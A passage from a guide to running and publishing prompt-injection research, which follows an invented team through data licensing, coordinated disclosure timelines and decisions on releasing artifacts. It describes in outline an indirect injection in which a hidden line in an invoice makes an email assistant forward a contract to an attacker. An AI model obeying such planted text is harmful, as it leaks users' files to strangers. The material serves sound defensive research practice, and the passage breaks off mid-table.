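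The search method can't explain a gap this large. The researchers looked for likely file names instead of scanning everything, but full scans of 345 data sets showed that this search had missed the licences completely in only five. They suggest that the platforms' designs partly explain the gap, since Hugging Face treats the licence as a field on the data set's page, while GitHub users expect a separate file.

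Jewitt and colleagues argue that when the licence text is missing, ordinary copyright may apply, which would give no permission to reuse the work. That is possible, but a missing file does not prove infringement. An owner who forgets to attach the licence does not infringe their own copyright, and their choice of label is good evidence that they meant to share the work. Somebody who passes on another person's work without the required notice may well breach the licence, but the audit did not determine whether any particular person had. The name "permissive washing" also does not fit every case, because it suggests an intention to mislead, which the researchers say they did not try to infer.

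A team using such a data set can often fill the gap by adding the standard licence text to its own copy and asking the maintainer whose name belongs in the notice. A false claim of ownership is much worse because adding a file does not fix it. The audit did not test for false claims.

In the older audit, from 2025, Jewitt and colleagues examined 362,424 links between a model and an application and reported that 35.5% dropped restrictive licence clauses. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, typically with limits on how people may use the model, and the application had a permissive licence.

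That result depends heavily on how the researchers judged compatibility. Under two other sets of rules, which largely ignore machine-learning licences, conflicts appeared at only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same kind of step. Ignoring those licences misses real obligations, so the higher figure has some merit. But many applications contain only the model's name and download the model when they run. A developer who puts an MIT licence on such an application may be licensing only their own code. The 35.5% is therefore better read as the share of links that somebody should check than as the share that broke a licence.

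The audit found licence conflicts in 17.5% of the 79,667 links at the earlier step, from data set to model. Most often, a model that used share-alike data was labelled with a permissive licence. A team that moved BIPIA's altered tables into a folder under the MIT licence would be making a similar change from share-alike to permissive terms.

Neither audit specifically sampled security benchmarks or followed text from one data set into another, which is how most borrowed material enters a benchmark. The invented team therefore cannot use the audits' percentages to estimate how likely its own benchmark is to have the wrong label. The percentages are still a good reason to open the files and trace the sources, which might take a day or two for 120 cases.

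### An inventory for the 120 borrowed cases

The invented team makes a spreadsheet with one row per case. Each row records where the outside text and the hidden instruction came from, who owns each, which version the team downloaded, and the terms it found at the original source. The team saves a dated copy of those terms, as it does with companies' policies. *MaliciousSkillBench* similarly records the exact revision of each source, and *TRL-Bench* notes the licences its makers saw while preparing the release. If an owner later stops offering material under a Creative Commons licence, people who already have the material and follow the licence's conditions keep their rights, but the team would have to show which licence it had relied on.

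Suppose 70 cases in the inventory are under the MIT licence at every layer, 30 are under CC BY-NC 4.0, and 20 use text from a source that permits research but forbids redistribution.

| Permission | 70 MIT cases | 30 non-commercial cases | 20 cases with no redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run them | Yes | Yes, for non-commercial research | Yes, but ask before sending them to a provider |
| Alter them | Yes | Yes | Ask if the terms do not mention it |
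| Publish results | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless an agreement limits this |
| Publish excerpts | Yes, with the notice if substantial | Yes, with credit, for non-commercial purposes | Only with consent or under an exception |
| Pass on copies | Yes, with the notice and licence text | Yes, with credit, for non-commercial purposes | No |

The 70 MIT-licensed cases are the easiest. The team can change the names in them, run them on all three models and release the altered versions beside its own 80 cases. It only needs to keep the original copyright notice with them, rather than replace it with one that names the team alone.

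The 30 non-commercial cases can go in the same public release, but in a separate folder with their own licence file and a note of what the team changed. If the whole archive had a single MIT label, a company would think it could use these cases in a paid testing service, which the team cannot permit. Printing one in the paper is a smaller problem, but if a commercial publisher sells the proceedings, the owner might object that this use is commercial. A short excerpt may qualify as quotation, but the team can avoid the question by printing one of its own cases instead.

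Most of the work is on the 20 restricted cases. The team first asks the owner whether it may alter the texts and whether sending them to a model provider counts as redistribution. Running each case five times on each of the two commercial models takes 200 runs on providers' machines. If the owner objects or does not reply, the team can run the cases only on the open-weight model, for 100 runs, and report that result separately.

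The team must also keep these cases out of everything it publishes. Running them on all three models produces 300 logs, and the team has to remove the message from each log, along with any part of the model's answer that repeats it. Screenshots and the files the team uploads for peer reviewers need the same check. Other researchers can still get the originals through a link to the source, a script that rebuilds the cases, or access controlled by the owner, where the terms allow it.

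Holding back the 20 restricted cases leaves 180, or 90% of the set, that anybody can inspect. The paper should give success rates with and without the restricted cases. If attacks succeed in 30% of runs on the 180 public cases and 50% on the 20 restricted ones, the overall rate is 32%. If the paper gave only that rate, somebody who repeated the study with the public cases and got 30% might think the original result was wrong.

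The team could also replace the 20 cases. Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the idea behind it, so the team may write its own supplier invoice to test the same weakness. It should start from a short description of the weakness rather than the restricted text, since a close paraphrase can still infringe. Replacing the cases seems better if the team has not yet run the main experiment. The original cases are worth the extra trouble if the team wants to compare its results with earlier work on the same benchmark.

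### When the law allows more than the licence

Copyright law allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission, often including research. The uses it allows depend on the country.

In the United States, the main exception to copyright is fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used and the effect on its market. A university that uses 20 short texts in private tests and does not compete with their owner would have a reasonable argument. But the person accused of copying has to establish the defence, and arguing it can be expensive. As Jewitt and colleagues point out, American courts reached different results in two disputes over AI training in 2025. One rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, and another accepted it on the evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both cases concerned training, not testing, so they offer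 only indirect guidance for the invented team.

British law has a narrower exception, which lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research. A contract cannot override this exception, but researchers need the copyright owner's permission to transfer the copy to anyone else, and sending a text to a model provider might count as a transfer. European Union law gives research organisations a similar right to copy works for text and data mining, which contracts also cannot override.

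It's unclear how well either rule fits an attack study. Text and data mining usually means analysing a collection of texts to learn something from them, whereas the invented team gives a text to a model to learn about the model. A court might regard that as analysis of the text too, but the team shouldn't assume it would.

An exception may also not protect the team from a contract claim. If the team signed an agreement to obtain the 20 cases, the owner could sue for breach in the United States even if the copying was fair use. None of these exceptions gives a general right to post complete cases online. A team with members in several countries should get legal advice in each one before it shares the files, because copying that is lawful in Leeds may not be lawful in Boston.

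## Reporting the flaws found

Suppose the third of the ten messages that the hypothetical team sends by hand succeeds. A hidden line in an invoice makes the commercial email assistant forward a fake contract to the mailbox the team uses as the attacker's. The same message could steal a real contract from any of the product's customers, so the team has to get the flaw fixed without teaching criminals how to use it.

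### Confirming the flaw with few runs

A single success can come from a mistake, such as a forwarding rule left over from an earlier test. The team therefore resets both mailboxes and sends the same message until it works a second time. Anthropic asks people who test its systems to exploit a flaw no further than is "minimally required" to prove that it exists, a sensible limit for testing any company's product. The second success takes two more attempts on average if the attack works half the time, and ten if it works a tenth of the time. The team should cap the number of attempts beforehand and, if it reaches the cap without a second success, report that the attack worked only once.

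This short test overstates the success rate, because the team chose a message that had already worked and stopped as soon as it worked again. The team can measure a rate more accurately on its own assistant, where 20 more runs affect no one else. That rate may differ from the product's, so the company needs both counts. The team needs a longer series on the product only if the company asks for one, as OpenAI in effect does with its 50% threshold.

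### Finding everyone who can fix it

Several companies may be able to stop the same leak, and the main experiment gives some clues about which ones to tell.

| Who | A possible fix | A clue that points to them |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to resist such instructions, or filter them | The attack works on this model but not on others in the same application |
| Application maker | Ask the user before sending a file to a new address | The attack works on all three models |
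| Tool maintainer | Make the mail connector check who may receive a file | The connector carries out a request that it should refuse from any model |

These clues are weak, because an attack can fail on one model for reasons unrelated to its safety training. The team also can't swap parts inside the commercial product. The team should report the flaw to the product's maker first, and also to a model provider if the attack works on that provider's model in the team's own assistant.

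Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a 2025 summary of a proposal by 34 authors, that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Telling several takes some care, because Anthropic asks researchers not to mention a flaw in its systems to any third party without its written permission. Researchers remain free to report similar flaws in other companies' services, so a team that finds the same weakness in two providers' models can send each provider only the results for its own model.

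### What to put in the report

With ordinary software, an engineer can usually install the same version, enter the same input and see the same fault. An assistant may leak a file on Monday and refuse the same request on Tuesday, either by chance or because the provider has changed the model. The report has to help the engineer tell these two causes apart.

Longpre and Appel propose a standard AI Flaw Report, which identifies the system and gives timestamps, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. Tags help the company decide what to handle first. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend statistics on how often the bad output appears. The invented team's report could contain:

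| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Product and model version | The product's name and plan, the exact model identifier if the product shows one, and the identifiers of the models in the team's own assistant |
| Dates | The time of every attempt, with the time zone |
| Settings | Connected tools, memory on or off, and, for the team's own assistant, standing instructions and sampling settings |
| Steps | The user's request and the full text of the invented invoice |
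| Definition of success | The contract arrives in the attacker's mailbox |
| Attempts and successes | 2 of 5 on the product, 6 of 20 on the team's own assistant |
| Harm | Anyone who can email a user can obtain that user's files |
| Other recipients | The model provider, told on the same day |
| Publication | The date the team proposes |

The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. Six successes in 20 attempts is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. If an attack works 30% of the time, an engineer who tries it three times has a 34% chance of seeing it fail every time and may close the report. The team can make this less likely by recommending at least ten tries, since ten would all fail only 3% of the time.

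The report does not need to include any real person's data, because the invented contract proves the leak. Anthropic tells researchers to report any accidental access to data on its systems and not to keep any of that data.

Companies also want to know that a person has checked the finding. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close AI-written or scanner-generated reports that prove false or purely theoretical. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. Jailbreaks are outside its bounty, but it accepts them at a separate email address.

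### When there is no patch

Software disclosure developed around faults in particular products. The finder tells the maker, the maker writes a patch, and the finder publishes after users have had time to install it. A flaw in an assistant may have no patch, since retraining the model might cut an attack's success rate from 30% to 3% without removing the weakness. The same attack may also work on competitors' models, and the general weakness may have been public for years even if nobody has published the exact message that exploits it.

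Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the non-profit AI evaluator last updated in August 2026, deals with this by dividing flaws into two categories. A "security vulnerability" is reproducible and meets three conditions:

- It is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable.
- Malicious actors could use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
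- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally reports the flaws it finds to the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce publishes within 60 days of the report, unless the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw and both sides agree to wait longer. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems probably share the flaw.

Transluce mostly studies "behavioral flaws", such as flattery, manipulation and hate speech. These include most weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but Transluce treats the most severe, such as universal jailbreaks, as security vulnerabilities. For behavioral flaws, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely stop customers from choosing a safer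 product.

The reasoning is sound for a chatbot that flatters people, because a 60-day wait would protect nobody and criminals gain little from learning about the flaw. It works less well for a dangerous flaw without a fix. Such a flaw fails the third condition, so its developer has a weaker claim to advance notice, yet attackers can use it for longer than one that a patch will close. Transluce partly covers this case by allowing itself to withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially if nobody can patch the system. Open-weight models are an example, since their makers can't recall downloaded copies.

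The invented team's leak could fit either category. Nobody has a specific fix for a model's general tendency to obey text in an email, but the application maker can feasibly fix this leak by requiring the user's approval before a file goes to a new address. The team should treat a leak like this as a security vulnerability whenever somebody can block the harm, even if nobody can fix the model's tendency.

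Transluce also reserves the right not to warn companies that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to behave better, but the risk would fall on their customers, who did not write the disclosure policy. A team that fears retaliation can instead ask an outside coordinator to pass on the report. USENIX suggests using a coordinator, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, when a flaw is widespread or many parties have to work on the fix.

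Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center dedicated to AI. It would receive flaw reports and route them to everyone affected, from data providers to the companies that build on a model. This would solve a problem for outsiders, who often cannot tell which products use which model. However, a central collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to thieves, and every additional recipient could leak a report.

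*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed criteria for choosing which organisations learn early of critical flaws in widely used software: their role in protecting others, the time they need to act, and their ability to keep a secret. The software's maintainers would make the final decision, and each recipient would get only the detail its work requires. A centre for AI flaws could use the same criteria, but a flaw shared by several competing models has no single maintainer, so the centre would probably have to make the final decision itself.

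### Two papers that gave no advance notice

Researchers who study jailbreaks often have to decide whether to report a weakness that is already known. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026) reported jailbreaks of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the three companies beforehand, "because no novel technical vulnerability was identified". The successful attacks used general strategies already described in the literature. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers.

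The two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording is useful enough to an attacker to withhold, it is probably useful to the companies as well. They could not get it from the literature, but three emails would have been enough to share it with them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, published in October, also gave commercial providers no notice before submission. They give three reasons:

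- The harmful requests came from public benchmarks that the providers' models already face.
- The attack strategies came from published work.
- They did not release the full collection of successful attacks.

They still offer any provider in the study the attacks on its models, along with the model versions, dates and configuration needed to reproduce them. In future, they intend to notify providers before submission if they find unreported attack structures.

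That offer makes REPRO's approach the better of the two. But a provider can't ask until it finds the paper, and the attacks still work in the meantime. The reasons are also weaker than they look, because a provider that knows the benchmark's questions doesn't necessarily know which prompts defeat its current model. Withholding the collection limits the harm from publication but doesn't help the provider fix the flaw.

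USENIX expects more in its 2026 guidelines. Authors should disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless they can argue convincingly that a delay is better for users or for people in general. USENIX may reject a paper submitted without either the disclosure or the argument. Neither ADVERSA nor REPRO contains such an argument. Owiredu-Ashley, Alotaibi and Ahmed explain why notice seemed unnecessary, but not why users were better off without it.

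The guidelines apply only to papers submitted to USENIX, and they leave room for disagreement. One reviewer might accept that a new example of a published weakness is not a newly discovered vulnerability, while another might point out that a prompt that works today can hurt people even if its general type is well known. For known weaknesses, the best compromise seems to be for the team to send the provider the working prompts as soon as it has confirmed them, then publish the general finding when the paper is ready, without a long wait.

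### Why deadlines are getting shorter

For a new flaw with a feasible fix, the team and the company need to agree on a publication date. Ninety days has been a common limit. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days for a fix and up to 30 more for users to install it. A trial announced in 2025 kept those limits and added a public notice, about a week after each report, that names the vendor and product but not the flaw (Willis, 2025).

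In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter limits for reports sent from January 1, 2027.

| Period | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| From report to publication, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| From report to publication, all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| From an unanswered report to contacting an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
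| From a patch to full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| From report to publication, flaws attackers already exploit | 7 days | 7 days |

These limits cover flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, not reports that outside researchers make to Anthropic, as the company states in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The invented team therefore can't rely on the 30 days if it finds a flaw in Anthropic's own assistant. In its bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for written confirmation. The policy sets no date itself, but it refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. The team should therefore propose a date in its first message. It may ask for the 30 or 45 days that Anthropic gives others, but Anthropic hasn't promised to accept them.

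Anthropic says it made the change because AI models can now help write fixes, and because a flaw found with one model is increasingly likely to be found by someone else using another. Keeping the flaw secret for long then mostly protects attackers who have found it independently. Anthropic reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising, but its announcement includes no figure. At least one prominent example involves the two flaws in the programming language PHP that led to OpenAI's proposal. According to Zorz, the security company Calif found one of them using an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both.

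The argument that faster fixes justify shorter deadlines is weaker. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that by November 2 it had sent 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about 12% of those sent. Maintainers have not necessarily neglected the rest, since some reports were recent and the 3,225 sent without outside review may include false alarms. Still, Anthropic also writes there that patches "take a long time to create", which is hard to reconcile with the argument.

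Maintainers disagree about whether to keep flaws found by language models secret. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, quotes Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to assume that anyone can easily find such flaws and to stop keeping them secret. Coopersmith writes that other maintainers with similar floods of reports, including those of the Linux kernel, seem to agree. Holt (2026) replied in the same discussion that attackers may not be looking at small projects, so immediate publication could create a danger that did not exist. Even when AI writes the fix, a maintainer has to test it and prepare a release. Holt would not expect 90 days for this but would like a few.

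Anthropic acknowledges that the new limits may put more pressure on maintainers. It will suggest a patch where possible and agree on a pace before sending a project a large batch of findings. It may add 14 days if a maintainer is making progress and asks for more time, and it will negotiate a separate timeline for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The new limits exclude AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them.

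A 30-day deadline may suit an email assistant better than a small open-source project. The company runs the product on its own servers, so it can add a confirmation prompt for every customer at once. Retraining a model takes longer. Before agreeing to a date, the team should ask which kind of fix the company plans. The team could accept 30 days for the prompt while the provider keeps working on the model.

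Until that date, the team should also avoid public hints about the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. If that is right, even a talk title that names the product and the type of flaw could shorten the time the company has to fix it.

### Fitting the date to a conference

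The second submission deadline for USENIX's 2027 symposium is January 26. Suppose the invented team reports the flaw to the company that day, just before submitting the paper. The team should have reported the flaw earlier if it found it earlier, but this case leaves the company the least time.

| Date in 2027 | Days since the report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 25 | 30 | Anthropic's new limit for serious flaws would end |
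| March 12 | 45 | Anthropic's new limit for other flaws would end |
| March 27 | 60 | Transluce's usual limit would end |
| April 26 | 90 | The traditional limit would end |
| May 6 | 100 | USENIX tells authors its decision |
| June 3 | 128 | Final papers are due |
| August 11 | 197 | The symposium opens and USENIX publishes the paper |

The flaw is 197 days old when the paper appears in the proceedings, more than twice the traditional limit, so the conference's timetable gives a company plenty of time. But USENIX lets authors post preprints and give talks during review. If the team posts a preprint on February 9, the company has had 14 days, less than any limit in the table. Someone who agreed only that the flaw would stay private "until publication" might not expect that. The agreement should name a calendar date and cover every public version, including preprints, talks and code.

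The team also must not make users wait for a warning until the conference in August. If the company has done nothing by the end of the agreed period, the team can publish a short warning that leaves out the attack text and tells customers they can protect themselves by switching off automatic sending. If the company never replied, the team should have gone to a coordinator well before that period ended, perhaps after 15 days, as Anthropic plans to do.

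### Retesting the fix and publishing

When the company announces a fix, the team repeats the attack, after getting new permission if the original permission has ended. A few failed attempts are weak evidence that the fix works. If the company had changed nothing, an attack that worked 30% of the time would still fail five times in a row 17% of the time, and nine times in a row 4% of the time. For an attack that worked 10% of the time, the team would need 29 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%, so it may be better to ask the company to run the test.

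The team should also try messages the company has not seen. A filter can block the exact invoice in the report and let through the same instruction in different words. Transluce may hold back some attack text from its reports for this reason. If the invented team has 12 cases that exploit the weakness, it could send eight, tell the company that it has kept four for the retest, and run those four once the fix is in place. If two still work, the company has probably blocked only particular wording. The team then hands over all four and agrees on a short extension. The company can't study the held-back cases in the meantime, so the eight it receives should include every kind the team knows.

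USENIX asks authors to state whom they told about the flaws and what happened as a result. The paper should also give the dates of the report, the fix and the retest, with the model version for each if the product shows one. Changes to a model rarely fix a flaw completely, so the paper should report how often the attack worked before and after. If it worked in 6 of 20 runs before the change and 1 of 20 afterwards, the paper should give those counts and add that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the change had no effect.

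## Deciding what data and code to release

To check the invented team's success rate, a reader needs the paper's artifacts: the 200 test cases, the code of the assistant and the scoring program, and the logs of the 3,000 runs. The team can't post all of these because the owner of 20 borrowed cases forbids redistribution, 15 of the team's own cases could help attackers exploit a flaw that the email company has not yet fixed, and the logs repeat the text of both sets of cases. Privacy is a minor concern here because the team invented its mailbox, but a study of donated mail would have to withhold far more.

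### What USENIX asks for

Every paper submitted to USENIX's 2027 symposium needs an Open Science appendix that tells reviewers where to find the artifacts or why the authors cannot provide them. USENIX accepts reasons such as licensing restrictions, adversarial risk and harm to study subjects. Its 2026 wording on adversarial risk was narrower, allowing authors to withhold a method that criminals could use "before defenses are deployed". The 2027 wording has no such time limit, so it might also cover an attack that nobody can fix. ACM CCS's 2026 template adds concerns about responsible disclosure to these reasons.

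A good reason to withhold a file from the public may not apply to reviewers. For 2027, USENIX asks authors to submit even private artifacts if at all possible and to mark them as private in the appendix. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may open them. If authors can't share a file even this way, for instance because of a non-disclosure agreement, they have to explain the omission. USENIX then accepts the paper only on condition that the authors make public everything they can.

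Reviewers can also reject a team's reasons for withholding files. In its 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX warned that authors would then have to provide the files or lose their paper's acceptance. It required permanent hosting, recommended the research archive Zenodo and did not accept GitHub. Authors could put sensitive files behind Zenodo's access-request feature, but if they restricted the harmless files too, USENIX would withdraw the paper's acceptance. The invented team therefore can't use its 15 dangerous cases as a reason to restrict the whole study.

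If the team submits its paper on January 26, 2027, it has until January 29 to upload the artifacts. After that it can't change them, and the links must work until May 18. The team should include the 15 unfixed cases in an encrypted archive and put the password in the appendix, because anyone who found the link could otherwise read them. It should clear this with the company first, since an agreement to keep the flaw private may not allow sharing it with reviewers. The 20 restricted cases stay out of the upload, because giving copies to reviewers is still redistribution.

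### Six forms of release

A team can choose a different form of release for each file.

| Form | What others can do | What they lose or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Repeat the test years later | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Link to the source | Read the original | The text, if its owner edits or removes it |
| Rebuild script with checksums | Repeat the test and know that the text is the same | The case, if the source changes or disappears |
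| Altered or summarised data | Recalculate the tables, or test something similar | The chance to check the original texts and labels |
| Access on request | Everything, if the owner approves | Time, and perhaps any answer at all |
| Nothing | Check the arithmetic printed in the paper | Any check of the experiment |

A full copy is best for checking results, so the team should release one unless a licence, a person's privacy or a specific risk requires a form further down the table.

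### When a link or script stops working

Researchers can link to source data instead of copying it, but the source then stays under somebody else's control. In *TERMINALWORLD*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 1,530 tasks for AI agents from recordings that programmers had posted on asciinema, a site for sharing command-line sessions. They publish the instructions, solutions, software environments and tests they made from the recordings, but link to each original recording instead of rehosting it. If a programmer deletes a recording, the link stops working, which Chu and colleagues see as a way to respect the programmer's right to be forgotten.

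A task still runs after the link to its original recording stops working, but readers can no longer check the task against the recording. Three of the researchers made that comparison for 150 tasks. By majority vote, 136 kept the recording's purpose and 14 had drifted from it, for example by testing only a secondary step. Deleting a recording removes less than the programmer might expect, because the task's solution, a cleaned-up version of the programmer's own commands, stays in the data set.

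Chu and colleagues dropped under 1% of their 80,870 recordings because outside resources had become inaccessible. This is mildly reassuring, but their other filters may already have removed many recordings with the same problem, and the figure is weak evidence of how many links will work in five years.

A source that changes can cause more trouble than one that disappears, because a reader may not notice the change. *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that works out how to install unfamiliar software. The paper releases its own code, the installation instructions the system generated, summaries of the logs and lists of the repositories' addresses. It releases no third-party source code, so each repository stays under its owner's terms. The system succeeded on 197 of 212 repositories (92.9%). If ten of the 197 later changed so that the instructions no longer worked,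 somebody repeating the test would get 187 successes (88.2%) and might blame the system. Listing the exact version of each repository as well as its address can prevent this mistake.

Web pages rarely have version numbers, but a checksum can do much the same job. It is a short code calculated from a file, and with a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one comma produces a completely different code. For each of its 20 restricted cases, the invented team publishes one checksum for the source text and another for the finished case. Its script then takes four steps:

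1. It downloads the page from the owner's site and extracts the text.
2. It compares the text's checksum with the published one.
3. It changes the names and dates and inserts the hidden instruction.
4. It compares the finished case's checksum with the published one.

If the download fails, the page has probably been moved or removed. If the text does not match at step 2, the owner has either edited it or redesigned the page in a way that changes what the script extracts. If the source text matches but the finished case does not, the fault is in the script or the software that runs it.

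A checksum can't restore the old text or show how much of it changed, so a corrected typo and a rewritten article both produce a mismatch. A reader who gets a mismatch should leave that case out and report the omission. The team also has to keep the owner's text out of the script, for instance by storing each change as a position and a new word. Before publication, somebody should run the script from a home connection, because a university network may give access to subscription pages that most readers can't open.

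### Summaries and access on request

Some attack studies produce material that is dangerous regardless of who owns it. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MECHAUDIT-40*, ran 40 kinds of attack on five open-weight models to test whether a model's internal activity can reveal an attack. They keep the raw harmful requests and outputs, the working "poisoned" records (planted texts that mislead a model) and the tampered models in a restricted partition. Their public material includes checksums, model versions, derived measurements, totals and harmless examples. Reviewers also get an index that links each claim in the paper to the files that support it.

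A reader can use these files to rebuild the tables and figures and to check that the totals follow from the intermediate records, but not to check whether the labels in those records are right. Automated judges labelled 192,500 runs, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are not absolute truth. Somebody has to read the output to find a wrong label, and the harmful outputs are in the restricted partition. The ethics and open-science sections don't explain how an outsider could apply to see them.

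Even a clear offer to share data may not give other researchers access. *Data sharing statements* reports that when researchers emailed 419 authors who had promised clinical study data on request, only 137 replied. 43 of them (about 10% of everyone contacted) were able or willing to share, and another 49 would share if certain conditions were met. Refusals may be less common for invented emails, which contain no patients' records, but most of these authors never answered. A security team could easily leave requests unanswered too if its only contact is a doctoral student whose university address expires. It is better to use an archive's request system, give two people authority to approve requests, and state who qualifies and how soon they will hear back.

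### Publishing attack text or withholding it

Researchers who collect successful attacks have differed on whether to release them. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, posted the data from a public prompt injection challenge on Hugging Face. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark of 4,700 attacks that its makers intend to keep as a private leaderboard.

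Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published some of their attacks and shared the rest privately. Their competition drew 464 participants and produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. They selected 2,679 of these attacks for a benchmark and published 95 that had worked against the open-weight model Qwen but against no closed model. They also released the testing software without the other attacks, and offer to run the full benchmark on request. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models, and government institutes in Britain and the United States received everything.

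This arrangement lets other researchers compare their models on the full benchmark without giving them working attacks on commercial products. But Dziemian and colleagues chose the public attacks partly because they fail against closed models, so they are a poor test of a new defence. Anyone who wants a harder test depends on the benchmark's owners to run it.

The first reason to publish attack prompts is to let others reproduce the experiment. A general description is rarely enough, because a small change in wording can decide whether an attack works. Owiredu-Ashley saw no "commensurate research benefit" in publishing the withheld jailbreak prompts. That seems to underrate the benefit, because the same paper studies how reliably automated judges recognise a jailbreak, and readers can't assess a judge's verdict without the material it was based on. Owiredu-Ashley does offer the full materials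 to researchers who request them.

Defenders can use published attacks too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends open publication in JailbreakBench, a benchmark for jailbreaks, because companies can train models to resist the published prompts and criminals can already produce such prompts with public code. JailbreakBench's makers also showed their material to leading AI companies before publishing it. The argument about public code is good for automated attacks, but it doesn't apply to a handwritten message that defeats one company's email assistant.

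Research on ordinary software provides better evidence that releasing attack code helps defenders. According to *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026), for 33 of the 45 flaws it evaluated, code demonstrating the attack was public a median of 22 days before the first published detection rule. The study's tool turns such code into detection rules, so publishing the code could have given defenders rules sooner.

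Publication also helps attackers, and it may help them before it helps defenders. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared software flaws that became public immediately with flaws that finders first reported privately. Immediate disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more of the potential targets, especially when defenders had many other flaws to deal with. The total volume of attacks was about the same. In a summary for LSE Business Review, they write that the attacks also ended sooner, probably because defenders reacted faster. They caution that their data, drawn from 2.4 billion security alerts at 960 firms, does not show that limited disclosure is better.

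On this evidence, withholding delays attacks but may not reduce their number. The delay is valuable mainly if a company uses it to fix the flaw. However, the study compared ways of announcing flaws and did not isolate the effect of publishing a working attack.

Other evidence on the risks of release is mixed. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites an earlier study of 18 flaws that criminals were already using in secret, in which the volume of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold after disclosure. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes public attack code and real attacks as "only loosely linked", because criminals leave much of the public code unused and often have their own. Withholding attack code also gives less protection than it used to. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025), models much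 weaker than current ones recreated working attacks for 8% of the tested flaws using only the public descriptions.

The points above concern ordinary software. An attack prompt may stop working after the next model update, but it takes almost no skill to reuse, which makes publishing it riskier. It may also work on products its author never tested. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to several families of models.

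The sensible rule for the invented team is to publish by default and temporarily withhold any attack that works on a product somebody can still fix. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) follows a stricter rule. Its authors are withholding their data set and the details of attacks on particular systems until every affected company has been notified and has had a standard period to make repairs. Until then, they report only overall success rates. Even afterwards, they plan to give their attack generator and detector only to vetted researchers. Restricting the detector might stop attackers from practising against it, but it also keeps a defence from unvetted small companies.

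### What a licence can enforce

The team might want to publish its cases under a licence that allows only defensive research. Such a licence could cover the 80 cases the team wrote, but it could not take away rights that the owners of the borrowed cases have already given to everyone.

A use restriction works best on people who can be identified and have something to lose. The page *Request access to HarmURLBench* shows how a data set's owner can combine a restriction with screening of applicants. Applicants identify themselves and agree to use the data only for research on safety, evaluation and defences, not to pass on the web addresses or saved pages, and to honour takedown requests. The owner reviews each application by hand. If an applicant later puts the data in a commercial product, the owner has a record of the promise and can demand that the use stop, or sue.

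A criminal will ignore the licence, and the team can't see what people do on their own computers. Somebody who gets a copy from a third party has not agreed to the licence, although copyright may still limit further copying. Anyone may write a new message based on the same idea, because copyright does not protect ideas. If the team does learn of a breach, the university has to be willing to pay for a lawsuit to enforce the licence.

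Restrictions can also deter people who would use the data responsibly. An engineer at an email company may avoid cases marked "research only", even though running them before a launch would protect customers. The team should therefore release its public cases under a standard permissive licence, with a request that users attack only systems they own or have permission to test. If another researcher needs the 15 unfixed cases early, a signed agreement makes sense.

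### The release list

Twelve of the team's own 80 cases exploit the flaw it reported, and three more are so similar that their wording would reveal it. The team withholds these 15 and sorts the other 185 cases in the full set by their licences.

| Cases | Number | Released with the paper | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own, safe to publish | 65 | Full copies | CC BY 4.0 |
| Borrowed, MIT | 70 | Full copies, with the original notices | MIT |
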